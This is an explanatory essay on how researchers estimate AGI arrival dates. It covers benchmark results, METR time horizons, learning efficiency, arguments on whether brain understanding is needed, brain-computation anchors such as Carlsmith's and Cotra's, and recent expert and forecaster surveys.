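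OpenAI had complained about ARC-AGI-3's official test harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from keeping its reasoning between actions and condensing its history. According to The Decoder, the model had scored only 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps the comparison between companies fair.

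Both sides have a point. A person who plays one of these games remembers why she made her last move, so the harness that preserves reasoning better matches the conditions under which people took the test. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with notes alone, and Astra failed more than a third of the test by that standard.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Newer models have since caught up. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, so these scores should probably be compared with its 99.9% rather than with 62.7%.

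Progress in mathematics was about as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch later found errors and published a corrected set of 43. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

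### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure ability on longer work. It gives models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that can be written as

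P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1 and h is 16 hours, the model should succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 4 hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the machine may finish much faster than a person would. METR also warned in 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

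Other choices also affect the estimates. When METR (2026) changed its task set, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

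A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon also doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

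The models did badly where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it helps less with choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

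OpenAI's own records show a similar weakness. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind its newest models still came mostly from people, though one of them credited an agent with important suggestions.

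In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, models can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours could then take a specialist 4, which is not far from OpenAI's result at around 50% reliability. But at 80% reliability, Naam finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, so real work must also be harder for the models in other ways.

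Working out what someone wants may be one of these. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for.

Allen and Greaves dismissed building a mind from scratch partly because they saw no exponential improvement in AI. That reason no longer holds for tasks with checkable answers, where engineers have made such progress without a theory of how the brain thinks. But the best-measured abilities are also the easiest to train. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045 if judgement, or learning over months and years, turns out to be much harder.

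### Learning from little data

Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on small amounts of text, cite estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. The table uses the upper figure and assumes that a token is three quarters of a word.

| Learner | Words | Compared with the child |
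|---|---|---|
| Twelve-year-old in a talkative home | 84 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 225 billion | 2,700 times |
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 11 trillion | 130,000 times |
| Qwen3 (2025) | About 27 trillion | 320,000 times |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages and a great deal of law, medicine and programming, and no twelve-year-old knows all that. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the winning models were trained on at most 100 million words but scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions. So good grammar may not require much more text than a child hears.

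Small systems can also learn some kinds of reasoning with little data. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and the solver has to infer the rule. CompressARC, a program that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, gets about 20 to 34% of these puzzles right, according to ARC Prize. But it solves only about 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

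Children also learn from much more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that each of the two million optic nerve fibres carries about one byte per second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that a machine can't learn how the world works from text alone. But his estimate doesn't show that children need this visual data to think. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of it and still learn to speak and reason.

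### Learning on the job

A new lawyer spends her first year learning how her firm works, which judges are strict and which clients ignore advice. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to keep such information in notes or in its context window. This is the main reason GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. METR's tasks barely measure this kind of learning, because METR deliberately chooses work that a newcomer can do without background knowledge.

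Letting the weights change all the time causes a different problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first.

A team at DeepMind reduced the problem in 2017 by limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. They took the idea partly from evidence that the brain protects some synapses after learning, so neuroscience could help here again. Engineers might also avoid the problem by having the system keep better notes, much as the lawyer uses files. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of what the lawyer learns can be written down.

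### LeCun, Marblestone and Byrnes on what is missing

LeCun also used to argue that language models can't be reliable because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model can't recover from a mistake. Current models check and revise their work, and often complete tasks that take far more than 10,000 tokens.

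LeCun proposes building a "world model", a system that learns to predict what will happen next in the physical world and uses those predictions to plan. It would predict a more abstract description of a video rather than every pixel, leaving out details nobody can foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 his team at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could pick up and move objects with a robot arm in laboratories that hadn't appeared in its training. LeCun left Meta later that year to found a company that builds world models.

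If LeCun is right, language models won't become AGI by themselves. But his alternative is also an artificial network that engineers train on data, and he doesn't propose waiting for neuroscientists to explain the brain. So his criticism gives little support to the claim that AGI requires understanding the brain. Under a definition of AGI limited to cognitive work, the clumsiness of robots matters only if a machine needs physical experience to think well.

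The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the brain's goals may be what AI is missing. Language models mostly learn from one simple goal, predicting the next token. In 2016, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain trains itself on many goals, which differ between areas and change as a child grows. For example, a baby might have an inborn tendency to look at faces, which would give it the data it needs to learn about people. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Marblestone suggested that much of the brain's evolution went into shaping these goals, which could explain how people learn so much from so little.

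He wants detailed maps of the brain partly to find out what the goals are. Surveys of brain cells fit his idea fairly well. They have found especially many cell types in old, deep regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which would be expected if those regions contain many separate inborn reactions while the cortex learns in a more uniform way. But a variety of cells can have other causes, and nobody has yet identified a goal from a wiring map.

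Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies brain-like AI, uses a similar division in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He estimates that 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, "learns from scratch", meaning that at birth it holds learning algorithms and almost no useful knowledge. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which supplies inborn drives and reactions such as hunger and a fear of heights.

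In his view, someone building a brain-like AGI would need to understand only the brain's learning algorithms. They could ignore what an adult's cortex has learned, which is most of what makes the brain look so complicated, and most of the chemistry that runs the algorithms. They could also leave out many of the inborn drives, though he warns that a machine without anything like human social instincts might be dangerous. He expects language models to fall short of AGI, and points out that people developed science and industry without a library to imitate.

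An experiment on ferrets supports the idea of a general learning method. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the animals behaved as if they could see with that area. But it was less orderly than normal visual cortex, so its inborn structure seems to matter too.

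Byrnes accepts a weak version of the claim that AGI requires understanding the brain, but rejects most of the reasons for thinking that understanding is far off. The part he considers necessary, how brains adjust their synapses, is still largely unknown. But it could be small enough for one laboratory to discover, and AI researchers might find an equivalent without studying the brain.

### Can a theorem rule it out?

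In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim that no one can build human-like AI through machine learning in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has an ideal machine-learning method and as much data on human behaviour as she likes. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, but claim that finding the right program from examples is intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. They conclude that any AI built soon would be "at best" a decoy.

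*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) restates their problem and then criticises the proof. Ingenia receives examples of situations and the behaviour that followed, and she must find a program no longer than some limit K. For each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s is appropriate, out of all possible behaviours B. The program has to satisfy

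Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

where A(s) is what the program does in situation s. The fraction is the chance of behaving appropriately by picking at random. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies to a greeting are suitable, it is 1%. The extra amount ε can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast when situations get longer. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, so the theorem seems to rule out machines that are barely better than guessing.

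The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists believe to be intractable for good theoretical reasons. Someone receives examples, knows that either a short program gets every case right or no short program beats guessing, and has to decide which is true. If Ingenia had a reliable method, this person could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat guessing. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be easy to solve, so if it is intractable, Ingenia can't have such a method.

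But a solution to Perfect-vs-Chance has to work for every possible source of examples, including those that look like pure noise. A woman might, for instance, answer every question in an excellent secret code. A short program with the key could produce her answers, but no one could learn that program from examples without breaking the code. Real people's behaviour, by contrast, has a lot of structure, and learning systems may be well suited to finding it.

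*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* makes this objection in more general terms. The proof depends on an unjustified assumption about which situations and behaviours the learner might meet. To repair it, van Rooij and her colleagues would need to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, and account for how each learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

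Language models already choose suitable replies far more often than random guessing would. The standard in van Rooij and her colleagues' theorem is only that a machine beat guessing, so they couldn't discount this evidence by objecting that it isn't human-like thought. But the theorem concerns situations that grow longer without limit, so no finite test can contradict it, and it doesn't show how hard the problem is for situations as long as a conversation or a career.

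## What dates follow from estimates of the brain's computing power?

People who expect engineers to build AGI without a theory of the brain may still use the brain to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computing a brain does, then work out when that much computing will be cheap enough to buy. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does per second. A brain anchor is a quantity from biology, such as the brain's FLOP/s, that a forecaster uses to predict when AGI will arrive.

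### Retinas and synapses

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina because he knew how to program a computer to do much the same job. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each signal, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

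His earlier figure was ten times lower. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he got 10^13 by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a supercomputer of that speed, and human-level AI with it, by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 early, in 2002, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. That was a good forecast, because by 2020 a chip that did about 10^14 FLOP/s cost around $10,000. But in 1999 Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that machines of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, so he was allowing for a long delay between the hardware and the intelligence.

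Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, with each connection performing 200 calculations per second, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. At the price of the chip just mentioned, $1,000 bought about 10^13, 2,000 times less. Gaming chips provided more computing per dollar, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

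The figure of 200 is the weak point in Kurzweil's calculation. It is roughly the fastest a typical neuron can fire, and most neurons fire far more slowly most of the time. With an average of one pulse per second, his method gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate.

### Carlsmith's range

The most thorough estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he gives most weight to a count of the signals that cross synapses. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second in total. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what each signal does, matching the brain takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

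He also used physics to calculate an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit uses at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is under 10%. Both estimates assume that the right software already exists, and he warned that it might be very hard to create. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he thought the experts willing to talk to him might lean towards low figures.

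A computer needs memory as well as speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose computer didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so it had to work out the simulated brain's anatomy again at every time step.

### Is one neuron a whole network?

Carlsmith's range would be too low if neurons do much more than add up their inputs. In 2015 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued on his blog that they do, and put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, can produce their own electrical spikes, so he compared the processing inside a single neuron to several layers of an artificial network.

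David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London supplied better evidence for this in 2021. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a detailed computer model of one large cell from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the modelled cell, a single hidden layer was enough, which means that much of the complexity came from that receptor. One of the larger networks needs very roughly 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with one neuron, so 86 billion of them would need about 10^21 FLOP/s, which matches Dettmers's figure.

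Even so, 10^21 may be too high. Simulating every transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied takes far more arithmetic than the chip itself does, and someone who only wanted to play Donkey Kong could write a program that needs much less computation. Much of what a neuron does may likewise make no difference to what a person can think. The experiment shows that a cortical neuron is complicated, but it would take a different experiment to measure how much of that complexity a brain uses.

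### What thirty years of thinking costs

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but modern AI systems need far more computation to train than to run. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

The human equivalent of training is growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 (2023), or 20 times the human total, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 (2025), or 500 times the human total.

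| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training, compared with this | Grok 4's training, compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 times | 50,000 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | One fifth | 5 times |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

If 10^15 is about right, a shortage of arithmetic doesn't explain the gap between Grok 4 and a thirty-year-old. Either Grok 4's training uses each operation much less effectively than a brain does, or evolution gave the thirty-year-old a head start. The blogger Scott Alexander favours the head start in *Biological Anchors* (2022), because evolution has already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and childhood is only the last part of its training. The two explanations could both be true, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

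An estimate of the brain's computing power also can't show how close machines are to AGI. A method that wastes 99% of its operations might need a hundred times more computing, but no amount of computing will help a method that can't form lasting memories. If Dettmers is right, no company has yet used even a thousandth of the computing that a person's brain does by the age of thirty.

### How many years is an error worth?

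An enormous error in the brain estimate can move the date surprisingly little, because computing grows exponentially. If the true requirement is E times the estimate, and the computing available for training grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

log E / log g

The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown by a factor of four to five each year, partly because chips improved and partly because companies spent much more. Better chips alone would provide something closer to a doubling every two years.

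| Size of the error | Delay at fivefold growth a year | Delay if computing doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 times (the width of Carlsmith's range) | 6 years | 27 years |
| 10 billion times | 14 years | 66 years |

So the disagreement among neuroscientists barely affects the estimated date unless the spending boom ends soon.

The last row is the case that worried Vinge in 1993. He described a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than generally believed. If so, Vinge wrote, the hardware of 1993 might be "as much as _ten_ orders of magnitude short" of the brain's, and there might never be a Singularity.

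The fastest supercomputer of 1993 ran at about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Ten orders of magnitude more is 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so Vinge's minority and Dettmers gave nearly the same estimate. If computing speed had doubled every two years, a supercomputer would have reached that level in about 2059. But the fastest supercomputer of 2022 ran at about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which means speed had doubled every 1.2 years since 1993. At that pace, a single machine would reach 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s around 2033.

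AI companies have nearly reached the computing power in Vinge's worst case by connecting many chips. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The total, about 10^20 FLOP/s, is within a factor of six of Vinge's figure. He had also predicted that, in this worst case, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, but in 2010 he reported that it was still following Moravec's projection.

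Running a mind is easier than developing one, though. If a brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^30 FLOP in thirty years, or 2,000 times what xAI used for Grok 4. Closing that gap would take about five years if the compute used grew fivefold each year, and 22 years if it doubled every two years. Vinge expected a similar delay because he thought the software would need a lot of trial and error. He predicted that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

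### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. This definition differs slightly from that of AGI, but an effect that large would probably require a machine about as capable as a person.

She started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it to 10^16, on the assumption that engineers would do somewhat worse than nature. Artificial networks of the time did roughly 10 FLOP per second for each weight, or parameter, so the machine would have about 10^15 parameters. GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of that year, had about 10^11. From the way training costs had grown with the size of networks, she estimated that training would take about

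H × 10^30 FLOP

where H is the "horizon" in seconds. The horizon is how much experience the machine needs before it can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A model that guesses the next word finds out at once. One that runs a restaurant might wait months to learn whether a new menu was a good idea. If H is about 30,000 seconds, or eight hours, training takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra used a short, a medium and a long one. She added three more anchors that don't require choosing among these horizons, including the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution since the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with perhaps 10^20 of them alive at any moment. She assumed that each performed an average of 10^5 FLOP/s, about right for a nematode worm, which gives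 a total of 10^41 FLOP.

The last anchor gave the machine roughly 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The reasoning was that evolution searched for short genomes that build large brains, and engineers might do something similar. This reuses Kurzweil's genome argument for a different purpose. An obvious weakness is that genome size is a poor measure of an organism's complexity, since one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours.

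The requirements below are the typical values in a 2022 Epoch AI summary, and the weights are those Alexander gives in *Biological Anchors*.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
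| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

(Epoch AI gives the weights for the short and long horizons as 15% and 20%.) The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra's lifetime figure is ten thousand times the simple product of 10^15 and 10^9, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also thought that if the simple product were right, the AI systems of 2020 would already have been transformative, and they weren't.

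To turn a computing requirement into a date, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most anyone would spend on one training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

If the training run requires 10^33 FLOP, it would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. By 2040, cheaper chips would cut that cost by a factor of 256 and better algorithms by about another 256, leaving roughly $150 billion. The largest training budget would have grown to about $180 billion by then, so someone could first afford the run around 2040.

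Larger anchors give later dates. Cotra combined them all and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050) and about 78% by 2100. In 2022 she changed her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough.

### Can biology date an invention?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and Open Philanthropy, he says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know very little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to make the prediction unreliable.

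Yudkowsky thinks the brain's operations per second are no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than its power consumption. He illustrates this with a deliberately silly forecast that AGI might arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain uses 20 watts. Alexander's version has a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the moon.

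Yudkowsky also thinks a skilled designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain. Neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most, so the brain has to do a vast number of things at once to work quickly. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, and some problems take far fewer operations to solve that way. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computing. These points give good reason to doubt that a mind needs as many operations as the brain uses. But they concern what a designer with excellent knowledge could do, and Yudkowsky himself argues that nobody can predict when such a designer will appear.

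Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky replied that the report was meant to set bounds on the date, but Yudkowsky had read it as an attempt to pinpoint it. Training one gigantic network is a crude way to make AI. If it would work by some year, a cleverer method might well work sooner, so that year is a soft upper limit. Karnofsky thought the most important result was that computing power would probably pass even some of the very high anchors this century.

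An estimate is an upper limit only if there is reason to think the method would work. Evolution's success gives the highest anchor some support, but Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the animals' neurons and leaves out the environment they evolved in. The lower anchors depend more on guesses about what training can do. Karnofsky's reply also fits the tail of the report's distribution better than the median, which is what most people quoted.

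Yudkowsky anticipated a reply of this kind in the dialogue. He thought it was partly fair but still held that the biological estimate, on its own terms, gave very little information about when AGI would arrive. He had separate reasons for thinking 2050 was too late.

### How the forecast has fared

By early 2026 Alexander agreed that 2050 looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he compares the report's assumptions with what happened. Cotra was about right about spending and chip prices, and she foresaw that AI would improve mainly because companies used more computing power. She was badly wrong about algorithms, which she assumed would get about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that their efficiency grew by about 200% a year, which means it tripled annually.

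Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed a slower rate because progress on a broad ability seemed likely to be harder than progress on a narrow test. Later research found that the pace can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned readers about this part of the report: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The blogger Nostalgebraist had picked out the same passage as a reason for doubt.

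According to the figures Alexander uses, computing and algorithms together improved about 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. The gap between GPT-3, at about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's anchors, at about 10^35, is twelve orders of magnitude. By a simplified calculation, closing it would take 30 years at 2.5-fold a year, until 2050, but under 12 years at 10.7-fold, until around 2032. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's full model in 2025, its date for AGI moved from the early 2040s to about 2030.

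Alexander finds this encouraging because correcting one or two numbers makes a failed forecast match current opinion. But matching current opinion doesn't show when AGI will arrive. The correction also concerns how fast computing grows, so the biological estimate of how much computing a mind requires remains almost untested.

The exception is the lifetime anchor. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times Cotra's figure for a lifetime, and Grok 4 wasn't AGI by any demanding definition. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, which now looks about right or even too high.

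Alexander thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor as well, because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and they still aren't AGI. That conclusion seems premature, because the length of task a model can finish, which METR measures, is different from Cotra's horizon, which is how long a machine must wait for feedback during training. Language models learn mostly from guessing the next token, where feedback is immediate, yet some can now finish work that takes a person hours. If anything, this supports short horizons. No one has yet trained a model on the 10^32 FLOP that this anchor requires, and Grok 4 fell short by a factor of about 800.

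If growth continued at 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs would pass the short-horizon figure in 2028 and the medium-horizon figure around the end of 2030. If budgets stopped growing in 2025, while chips kept improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms threefold, training runs would not pass the medium-horizon figure until about 2034. Yudkowsky's objection applies to all these dates, because passing an anchor produces AGI only if that anchor correctly estimates the computation AGI needs.

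## When do forecasters now expect AGI, and does brain science enter their estimates?

Few forecasters still base their estimates on the brain. The dates quoted most often in 2026 came from asking experts, extrapolating measurements of AI systems, or both. The medians range from 2027 to 2098, and much of that range comes from how the questions were worded.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests) and others. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, summarises the fourth round of that survey, which was published in September 2026 but used answers from December 2024. Metaculus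 is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

| Forecasters | Answered in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | October 2026 | One system passes four fairly modest tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | October 2026 | One system passes four harder tests | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
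| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The year 2050 is the median only if that happens, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Multiplying the medians gives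 a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. (This is rough, because no single expert need hold both median views.)

Agreement that AGI exists could also come well after AGI itself, or before it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the same panel, shows how much this kind of wording can matter. Panellists were asked what share of them would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the institute described their answers as probabilities of rapid progress. But a panellist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects everyone to recognise it if it comes, would have zero as her best single guess for the share. The institute corrected its description and said that its main findings still stood. The AGI question avoids this mistake because its answers are probabilities.

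### Two questions, 56 years apart

The two AI Impacts dates show most clearly how a definition can change a forecast. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out the two questions, which have barely changed between rounds. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents are told to consider what is feasible and ignore how quickly it is adopted.

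In the 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task. It shouldn't be later, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations in the 2023 survey. Different researchers answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group having more optimists.

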